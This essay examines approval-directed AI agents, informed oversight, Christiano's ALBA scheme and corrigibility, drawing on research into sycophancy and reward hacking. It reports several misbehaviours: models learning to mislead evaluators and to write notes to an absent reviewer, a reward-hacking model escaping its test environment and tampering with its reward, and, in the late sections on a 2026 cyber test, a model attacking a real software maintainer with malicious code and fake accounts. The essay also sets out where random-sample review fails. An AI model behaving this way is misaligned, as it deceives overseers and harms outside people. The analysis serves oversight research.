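Being smarter than the agent is not enough if the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in March 2016. In his example, an overseer wants to train an AI system to create original art but can't tell it from plagiarism.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem with two agents. A strong agent B, which has a utility function U, oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action y and receives the reward B(y). B wants to set the rewards so that A does its best to maximise U(y). This works if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A can't predict which way B will be wrong:

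E[U(y) − B(y) | everything A knows] = 0.

Suppose A can either paint a picture of its own, which B would correctly rate at 0.6, or copy an obscure one it saw in training. The copy is worth only 0.1 to B, who wants something new, but B has never seen the original and would rate the copy at 0.8. A knows that B would overrate the copy by 0.7, so it copies.

B may be a far better judge of painting than A and still fall for this. A needs to know only one obscure picture, whereas B might have to search through every picture A has ever seen. Thinking for longer doesn't help B, because it can't discover a picture it has never seen just by thinking. A one-step reward doesn't help either, because A can carry out the whole trick in a single action.

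One natural remedy is to let B look at A's thought processes as well as its picture. According to *informed oversight*, another copy of the Arbital entry, B could then use all of A's information, but only if B understood something about how A's mind is built. *Informed oversight* seeks a solution that assumes less. It also considers rewarding A for producing its action in a provably random way, which might help in one special case but doesn't seem to generalise.

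Christiano later used the example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer may see everything the agent sees and still not understand what the agent understands. At the water company, Hugh and Arthur might have the same pressure readings, but only Arthur might recognise the pattern that comes before a pump fails.

A reader asked whether people who made such decisions themselves would run into the same unforeseen consequences. Christiano thought they wouldn't, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan understands why it works, unless they found it by luck or by a very powerful search. Arthur's proposals are different because his search can find plans that score well for reasons Hugh has never considered. Christiano added that Hugh doesn't have to understand everything that goes on inside Arthur, only the facts that Arthur "knows". This is a smaller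 task, though nobody has a general method for it.

Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, included informed oversight in their 2016 research agenda on advanced machine learning systems. They asked how to train a reinforcement learner to choose actions that also help an intelligent overseer assess its performance. For example, an agent that paints a picture might also have to list the pictures it drew on, and the overseer would then need a way to tell whether the list was complete. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk about the agenda, explains that they worked on learning systems because it was plausible that future general AI would have a lot in common with the machine learning of the day.

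### Growing the overseer

In February 2016, a month before he described informed oversight, Christiano published ALBA, an explicit scheme for making the overseer and the agent stronger in turn, over a series of rounds.

1. A human overseer scores the actions of a first AI system, A₁, and a learning algorithm trains A₁ on these scores. A₁ is quick and cheap, but less capable than the human.
2. The designers amplify A₁ by giving it much more time and computing power, along with other tools. The amplified system, B₁, is slow and expensive, but it should be wiser than the human who trained A₁.
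3. B₁ takes over as overseer and trains a new fast system, A₂, on its own approval.
4. The designers amplify A₂ into B₂, which trains A₃, and so on.

Each round produces a more able overseer only if amplification adds more ability than training loses. For example, if each trained system has 80% of its overseer's ability and amplification multiplies that by 1.5, each overseer is 1.2 times as able as the one before. After ten rounds, the overseer is about six times as able as the human. If training keeps only 60%, the factor is 0.9, and after ten rounds the overseer has about a third of the human's ability.

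The scheme also has to preserve good intentions. Christiano divided the work into three parts: learning a reward from the overseer's judgment, making the trained system behave well in situations that were absent from training, and amplifying a system without corrupting it. A failure in any of these carries over to all later rounds. If each round independently had a 95% chance of preserving what the human wanted, the chance of preserving it through ten rounds would be about 60%.

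One critic thought ALBA might be good in practice but doubted that it made sense in principle. The scheme treats alignment and ability as separate, assuming that an "aligned" system can become more capable and stay aligned. But a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances may be undefined or wrong in the strange ones a more capable system can bring about. Christiano agreed that it was reasonable to question his abstractions and that his whole approach might well fail on this point, though he thought "aligned" at a given level of ability had at least a plausible meaning.

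Christiano also wrote the scheme out as a program and ran it with mocked-up AI abilities, to specify precisely how it would work. In *alba*, the notes to that code, he described the system as theoretical for now, with "a number of deal-breaking problems".

### Who could do the job?

In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a March 2016 online discussion of the Go match, a commenter discussing ALBA asked what percentage of people could train an AI system to defer to their considered judgment without falling for persuasive but wrong arguments. The commenter's answer was "likely zero, but certainly very small". The first system would make the task harder because it would have to train the next one despite being less capable than a human.

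Christiano expected that about as many people could use a working scheme as can learn to write a compiler. Almost nobody else would need to oversee anything. A small group of trainers would get the system to do what the trainers wanted, and users would trust the trainers much as if they had hired them directly. The commenter objected that the trainers and their machines would be so much more powerful than the users that they could take the users' property. Christiano saw nothing new in this, since most people already can't understand the design of their cars or the programs on their computers, and they depend on the law to restrain the people who can.

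The commenter then described a harder case. A trading partner sends your AI system a proposal to merge your system with its own under a new design. The partner says your bargaining position gets worse with every second you spend thinking. Your system can't find an obvious flaw, but it isn't sure you would find the terms fair on reflection, so it asks you. It also warns you not to read the arguments, because a superintelligent system wrote them and they might manipulate you.

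This case lacks nearly everything that makes a slow overseer tolerable, since Hugh can't take three days and can't safely examine the evidence. Christiano liked the example and said he hadn't thought about bargaining in this way, though he still didn't expect the loss to be large. He agreed that counterfactual oversight has trouble when decisions are urgent. He suggested inventing such cases in advance and letting people judge them at leisure during training, but he wasn't sure this would work. He thought that if the system couldn't learn good enough answers from those cases, any other approach would struggle with the time pressure too.

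### When approval and good behaviour come apart

Language models have since let researchers test how reliable human approval is. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the first model towards replies with high predicted ratings. This is close to approval-direction in which a learned model predicts Hugh's approval and each action is one reply.

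In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse almost anything they said. OpenAI said a combination of changes had caused the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

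Flattery is easy to notice, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied errors that people missed. The researchers trained two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

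| | Rise in human approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate. Where a model was wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer about 24 percentage points more often after training, and the wrong program about 18 points more often. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but the question-answering model had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tend to write.

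Christiano could answer that three minutes is not "considering it at length". The correct answers in the experiment came from people without a time limit, so slower judges could see what the hurried ones missed. But one of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on judgments from people with unlimited time who were told to do their best, and training against it increased evaluators' errors the most. Patient judges evidently aren't enough if the reward model learns only part of what they know.

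People may also prefer a reply that is bad for them even when they fully understand it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later reported much the same pattern in *Science*, based on three experiments with 2,405 people.

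Raters have only a modest preference for replies that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons between replies. They subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable reply from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers, 8.6 among users of the Chatbot Arena website, and only 1.5 among annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference appeared where the user was right.

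The collections differed most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which are the cases that matter here. When a user made such a claim, Chatbot Arena's voters leaned towards the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the annotators in five countries leaned against it by 2.3. So the result depends heavily on who the overseer is and what the overseer is asked to do. This is encouraging for Christiano, who always meant to choose the overseer, Hugh, carefully.

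A weak preference can have a strong effect on an agent that maximises. Suppose raters favour the flattering reply 54% of the time. An agent that imitates their choices will flatter 54% of the time, but one that always picks the reply with the higher expected rating will flatter every time. In practice training is less extreme, and other parts of the reward counteract this effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that 14 models gave inappropriate agreement about seven percentage points more often when a matching profile of the user came directly before the question. These models weren't trying to predict anyone's approval, but the finding is still relevant because an approval-directed agent needs a detailed picture of Hugh.

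Developers can apparently do a lot about the problem. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the opinion implied by the user's question. Among current flagship models, scores in conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But all 18 models in the study became much more likely to go along with a claim when the prompt was an instruction instead of a conversation, which is less reassuring for systems meant to carry out instructions. Some other measures probably exaggerate the problem. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that common indicators of social sycophancy rise when researchers rewrite a human reply to engage more openly with the other person's view, even if its conclusion stays the same.

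### Do assistants make a better overseer?

Christiano never expected Hugh to judge difficult actions alone, so evidence about unaided raters counts only partly against him. Results with assisted raters are mixed at best. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Those who saw the model's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. The suggestions raised their accuracy where the model was right but made no meaningful difference where it was wrong, which is where the researchers most needed an independent human opinion.

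A machine could judge instead, but it might be too lenient. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four automatic evaluators with human judgments of agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A language model acting as judge passed 39.9% of the episodes in which the agent had failed the task, and failed only 1.8% of those in which it had succeeded. None of the four evaluators did better than a rule that always answers "compliant" at judging whether the agent had followed company policy.

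These are simple forms of help. Christiano had a more adversarial kind in mind, in which assistants look for faults in a proposal and can expose another assistant that misleads Hugh. Showing people a suggested answer is almost the opposite, because it gives them a reason to stop looking. Still, the results count against the idea that Hugh's judgment improves automatically when a clever machine helps him.

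### Move 37

The match that prompted the discussion of ALBA also produced the best-known example of a good decision that people didn't recognise as good. On 10 March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, which was slack by the standards of Go theory. *Move 37*, an illustrated account of the game, puts the probability that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000 and quotes a commentator who thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

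An imitation learner would almost never play such a move. An approval-directed agent would play it only if it expected a high rating, and a professional who glanced at the board would have given it a low one. If the best strategies in business or engineering also look bad to experts at first glance, an agent limited by Hugh's judgment will lose to one that isn't.

The example is a little unfair to Christiano's rule, because the commentator reacted on the spot, while the rule refers to Hugh's opinion after long consideration. A strong player with a week and a Go program to explore the continuations might well have come to approve of the move. If Hugh approved of each choice about which continuations to explore, as under internal approval-direction, Arthur could even find the move without Hugh ever having thought of it.

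Hugh could also approve without understanding. If AlphaGo has won nearly all its games, "play whatever the program recommends" is a sensible instruction, and Hugh can rate the recommended move highly based on that record. This works in Go because games are short and everybody agrees on who won. Christiano describes a case where neither condition holds, in which an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see how it turns out, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do.

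He nevertheless saw no reason why an approval-directed agent should be at a serious disadvantage to an ordinary reinforcement learner, although he expected imitation learners to fall behind by default. He thought an oversight overhead of less than 1% would be tolerable, and hoped that people might do much of the judging before the system was deployed.

His position is easiest to defend when results arrive either very quickly or very slowly. When a result arrives quickly and is easy to measure, Hugh can wait for it and base his rating on it, so Arthur can learn whatever a reinforcement learner can. But approval that depends on actual results turns Arthur into a reinforcement learner, as MONA points out, and Hugh's approval then no longer protects against strategies that game the measure. When a result takes decades, the reinforcement learner can't wait for it either, as Shah pointed out to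 Ngo, so both agents depend on somebody's prediction.

The disadvantage is probably largest in intermediate cases, where results can be measured within months but people can't tell why a strategy works. A company that rewards its agent for profit at the end of the year will sometimes get the equivalent of Move 37, and sometimes a fraud that the auditors missed. A company that insists on understanding each step will get fewer of both. How much it loses depends on how many good strategies people can't be taught to understand, and a single move in a board game is weak evidence about that.

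Byrnes thought the loss could be severe for new science. In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, he imagined an AI system that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up term. A model of today's supervisor couldn't interpret the term, so it couldn't rate the plan. A commenter replied that the AI didn't start with the concept either and must have built it from ideas closer to things people understand. On this view, designers could reward the AI for explaining the concept until the simulated supervisor can follow it, or reject the plan as nonsense if the AI can't explain it.

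This seems the right direction, and it is close to what Christiano called explicability. But the supervisor's feeling of having understood would then be part of the reward, and in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the question-answering model had already learned to write consistent, convincing arguments for wrong answers.

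## What changes when the system acts instead of answering

Arthur differs from an oracle even if Hugh understands its proposals well enough to rate them, because nearly all of Arthur's actions take effect before Hugh has looked at them. The table compares both designs with a goal-directed agent.

| | Oracle | Approval-directed agent | Goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Strong: only answers leave the box | Weak: it needs tools that affect the world | Weak, and escape may help it reach its goal |
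| Human check before any effect | On every answer | On a small random sample, and when the agent asks | None, unless its owners add one |
| Length of objective | One answer | The rating of one action | As long as the goal lasts |
| Source of plans | People, with the oracle's suggestions | The overseer's foresight, as the agent predicts it | The agent's own search |
| Response to shutdown | Gains nothing by resisting once it has answered | Stops if it expects the overseer to rate stopping highest | Resists if stopping would lower its expected score |

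An oracle can run on a machine with no connection to the water company's valves, which protects the water network even if the oracle's objective is wrong. Arthur has to control the valves to be useful. Designers can restrict its tools, for instance by letting it set valves without letting it send email, but each tool they add creates another way for a bad choice to cause damage. A goal-directed agent also needs tools, and it may have a reason to look for ways around the restrictions.

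An engineer sees every recommendation from an oracle before it reaches the network. Under counterfactual oversight, Hugh sees only a random sample of Arthur's actions and any that Arthur refers to him.

The objective stays almost as short-term when the system acts instead of answering. An oracle's objective ends with its answer and Arthur's ends with the rating of the current action, so neither gains by acting now to raise a later score. By contrast, an agent that minimises leaks over a year can gain from anything it does during that year.

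Engineers who use an oracle make their own plans or decide whether to adopt the oracle's. The long-term plans of Arthur, an approval-directed agent, depend on the foresight of Hugh, his overseer. If Hugh wouldn't see the point of a pump, even after long thought, Arthur won't order it. A goal-directed agent uses whichever plan scores best in its own search, including plans that nobody at the company would have thought of or wanted.

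An oracle loses nothing by being shut down once it has answered, whereas the leak-minimising agent expects more leaks if somebody switches it off. Arthur has no fixed attitude to the switch and does what it expects Hugh to rate highest. This entry in the table needs the most defending.

### The price of checking afterwards

Suppose the system sends a random 1% of Arthur's actions to Hugh, holds those back until he has judged them, and carries out the rest. Suppose too that Hugh recognises every harmful action he sees. The chance that exactly k harmful actions go through before one reaches him is 0.99ᵏ × 0.01, and the average of k is

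0.99 / 0.01 = 99.

The number of harmful actions that go through before Hugh sees one varies widely around the average. It is at least 69 about half the time, and nearly 300 or more about one time in 20.

Imperfect reviewers let more harmful actions through. In Christiano's protocol with two learners, the operator examines a sampled action only if the second learner challenges it. If that learner challenges 80% of harmful actions and the operator recognises 90% of those, the chance of catching a given harmful action falls from 1% to 0.72%, and the average number that go through before one is caught rises to about 138.

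Reviewing only a sample of actions can still be worthwhile when the harm is reversible. Suppose Arthur makes 10,000 valve adjustments a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and each harmful one costs $200 to put right. If Hugh reviews 1% of the adjustments, he will see the first harmful one after about ten days, by which time the damage will come to about $19,800. At two minutes per adjustment, his reviews take a little over three hours a day and cost about $1,700 over the ten days at $50 an hour. Reviewing every adjustment would cost about $167,000. Residents would also complain about low pressure, so the company would probably find out sooner.

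The average number of repetitions doesn't matter for an action like poisoning the reservoir, because the first one is already a disaster and has a 99% chance of going through. To have a 99% chance of stopping it, Hugh would have to review 99% of all actions, which is nearly the human check that approval-direction was supposed to replace.

Reviewing every irreversible action and sampling the rest seems clearly better than uniform sampling. If 200 of the 10,000 daily adjustments could do permanent damage, one engineer could check them all in under seven hours. But a person or program has to sort the actions first, and irreversible ones can look like any others. Updating a web page is usually harmless, for example, but an update could publish every customer's address. An attack on the operator's computer may also be irreversible, and in *Concrete approval-directed agents* Christiano considered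 it unclear how well his protocol would resist such attacks once AI systems were much more intelligent than their users.

### Many acceptable steps

A series of actions can cause harm even if a reviewer would approve each one. Lower water pressure means less leakage, so Arthur might propose cutting the pressure in one district by 0.5%, and Hugh would reasonably approve. If Arthur makes the same proposal 100 times and Hugh approves each time, the pressure falls to about 61% of its original level (0.995¹⁰⁰), and people on the top floors have no water.

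Random review does very little here. Hugh has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 cuts, but he will probably approve it because a 0.5% cut looks sensible. Each approval also teaches Arthur that such cuts are welcome. The short objective doesn't help either, because Arthur is only repeating an action that Hugh likes and has no plan to empty the top floors.

An oracle would not automatically prevent this, because an engineer can also accept 100 small recommendations one after another. But the engineer sees all 100 and has a fair chance of noticing that they go in the same direction. Hugh sees only one on average, so he needs to know what came before it, for example that the pressure is already 30% below last year's.

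That means he also has to judge the agent's record of its past work. *Concrete approval-directed agents* assumes for simplicity that both learners receive a complete description of the state, but it also lets the agent forget part of its history or write down information for later use. The system evaluates these decisions like any other action. This is sensible because if the agent kept no record of the first 60 pressure cuts, the 61st would look to him like the first.

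### Why Arthur would let Hugh switch it off

Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is Christiano's main alternative to a box, which limits what the system can do regardless of its preferences. Corrigibility is supposed to follow from how the system chooses its actions.

*Abstract approval-direction* considers an agent that has firm instructions to turn off but believes it would serve its users better by continuing. If the user would reward shutting down, the agent shuts down, "and that's that". Suppose Arthur expects Hugh to rate stopping at 0.9 and continuing at 0.2. Arthur's belief that it could prevent another 50 leaks affects the decision only if Hugh would take those leaks into account.

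For Arthur to stop, Hugh only has to prefer that Arthur stop, and Arthur has to know it. The goal-directed agent in the earlier example, by contrast, needed a bonus worth exactly 350 leak reports to make it indifferent to correction.

The rule also allows sensible exceptions. If Arthur is halfway through closing a large valve and stopping would burst the main, Hugh would presumably prefer it to finish and then stop. *Abstract approval-direction* accepts exceptions in extreme cases where the AI has good information, and argues that the user's judgment would take account of what the AI knows. An agent could therefore disobey because it rightly or wrongly thought Hugh would see the case as an exception, and Hugh may not be able to tell which at the time.

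Obeying the switch isn't enough either, because Arthur could stop whenever Hugh pressed it and still hide an alarm that would have made Hugh press it. Approval-direction deals with this in principle, since Hugh would rate hiding the alarm very low. But this works only if Arthur treats leaving an alarm off Hugh's screen as an action that Hugh would want to judge, which depends on what the designers count as an action.

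All of this assumes that Arthur predicts Hugh correctly. Hugh might have rated 1,000 jobs and usually given the highest ratings to those where Arthur got round an obstacle and finished. If nobody had ever told Arthur to stop in the middle of a job, a model trained on these ratings might predict 0.8 for "keep going" and 0.6 for "stop". Arthur would then carry on working after Hugh pressed the button, because it would be following its rule correctly but using wrong predictions. A machine with no network connection, by contrast, would stay offline however badly it predicted Hugh.

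Christiano thought such a basic mistake was unlikely, for the same reason he expected even a crude model of Hugh to predict that Hugh would object to being killed. He also expected smarter systems to make the mistake less often. But he was mostly discussing cases similar to those in training, and set aside whether the predictor would remain reliable in other cases. For those, he hoped to rely on adversarial training, which means training on cases designed to make the system fail.

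He also felt that the idea left something unexplained. A good reasoner can recognise that its own reasoning may be flawed and so act cautiously. An approval-directed agent acts cautiously because its overseer would want it to. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that this passes the problem to the overseer. That may be enough for safety as long as the overseer is cautious.

Other researchers have tried to make goal-directed agents accept correction without giving up their goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* converts nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates through designated channels. When the agent accepts an update, it receives the reward it predicts it would have earned if it could have prevented the update at no cost, so it has nothing to gain by resisting. In effect, the agent calculates the bonus of 350 reports that the engineers couldn't have known. The paper claims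 that the conversion doesn't reduce performance, whereas approval-direction limits the agent to what its overseer can appreciate. But the agent keeps its original goal between corrections, so people still have to notice that something is wrong and send the update in time.

### An overseer who wants an oracle

An early reader of the 2014 post pointed out that the overseer could make the agent behave like an oracle. Hugh would rate "write a report and wait" highly and rate any action that touched the network directly poorly. Arthur would then recommend valve settings and leave the engineers to apply them.

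This restores the human check wherever Hugh wants it. He could ask Arthur only for reports about the reservoir but let it adjust the street valves by itself, then relax the rule for the reservoir after a year of good recommendations. He wouldn't need a second machine. This is harder with a goal-directed agent, because an order to only write reports would interfere with its goal.

The arrangement is still weaker than a real oracle in a box. Arthur could open the valves and would refrain only because it expected a low rating. If it mispredicted Hugh's rating in an emergency, it might open them. The company can fix this by disconnecting the valves, but then it is relying on confinement again. Asking for oracle behaviour also means that someone has to read every report, which is the work the company wanted an agent to avoid.

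### How developers train agents now

Developers in 2026 generally train agents by rewarding them for doing well on large numbers of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, rather than building them on Christiano's rule. A task might be to repair a program or find a weakness in a simulated computer network. The reward is meant to track success at the task, so developers mainly need to know whether the model can get the reward without succeeding.

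Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking. In some cases automated monitors had correctly flagged an environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm. The account does not state how long the tasks are or whether individual steps earn their own reward.

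Two of the habits Anthropic found involve approval. In February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model had apparently learned what a judge might like to see and applied it where there was no judge. An approval-directed agent could easily pick up both habits, since a one-step objective doesn't stop it from adding things to that step to win approval.

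To study the effects of badly designed tasks, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly. Anthropic concluded that a lot of reward hacking in training can lead a model to carry out long sequences of harmful actions to succeed at a task.

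This is fairly strong evidence about faulty rewards, but it does not compare rewarding outcomes with rewarding approved actions. Better-designed outcome rewards might have prevented most of these problems, and some of them might also have arisen if approval had been given carelessly.

### The test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models to find out how much harm they could do. On 28 July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was deliberately running its tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off at the time.

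In a UK AISI cyber test, models were supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

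In its reasoning, the model had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this belief mattered in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the system periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real.

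The researchers let the model continue its task from each version, with another program simulating the results so that nothing reached the real internet. For each version, they also separately asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test. It took about four clarifications before Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

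Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, though, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it saw a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They suspect that training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but their evidence is indirect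 because they lacked details of the training.

### Judging an action and choosing it

The test did not make Mythos 5 choose its actions by an overseer's rating, so the attack was not a failure of Christiano's rule. But it does undermine a reassuring inference that people might draw from his argument about crude models, because knowing that an action is harmful protects people only if that knowledge determines what the system does. Mythos 5 could often tell that an attack would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway.

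An approval-directed agent is supposed to guarantee that connection. Before each action, it would in effect ask the question that the researchers asked separately, and then act on the answer. This check would probably have stopped Mythos 5 most of the time when the summary included all 16 clarifications, but it would usually have failed when the summary included none, because Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer in that case. The real incident was closer to the case with no clarifications, and its summary was even more misleading.

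A different model might have been a better judge. Most of the others consistently said that the attack would cause real harm, regardless of the number of clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. A judge that had not spent hours trying to break into a network might not have drifted similarly. Both findings are good arguments for getting the ratings from something other than the agent itself.

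But a separate judge that relied on the agent's summary could repeat the agent's mistakes. Once a summary describes a stranger as a "persona", an attack on the stranger looks like part of the exercise. Christiano's provision for evaluating what the agent writes down would help, if the reviewer noticed the word. The incident also shows a difficulty with his proposal that agents explain their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues mention a separate incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made it seem justified. An overseer therefore has to check an explanation's premises as well as its logic.

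Random review would have been a poor defence. If an attack takes 20 actions that Hugh would reject, reviewing a random 1% of actions gives him only an 18% chance of seeing any of them before the attack is complete. If the suspected cause is right, rewarding one action at a time during training might have helped, because a harmful step would have earned no credit for the success that followed it. But nobody has trained a comparable model that way and given it the same test.

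To see how common the problem was, the researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. This apparent progress came without a switch to approval-direction, but the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because it nearly always said that its results were fabricated.

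The models also gave different reasons for holding back. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The others mostly said the attack was harmful or outside the task. A more capable model will overcome more of these obstacles, so only the second kind of reason offers much reassurance. It is also the kind Christiano's rule would require.

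So far, developers have mostly responded by restoring safeguards an oracle would have had. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models without the usual cyber safeguards to run them in sealed environments with no internet access by default. In its own tests, a classifier checks for attempts to break out, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
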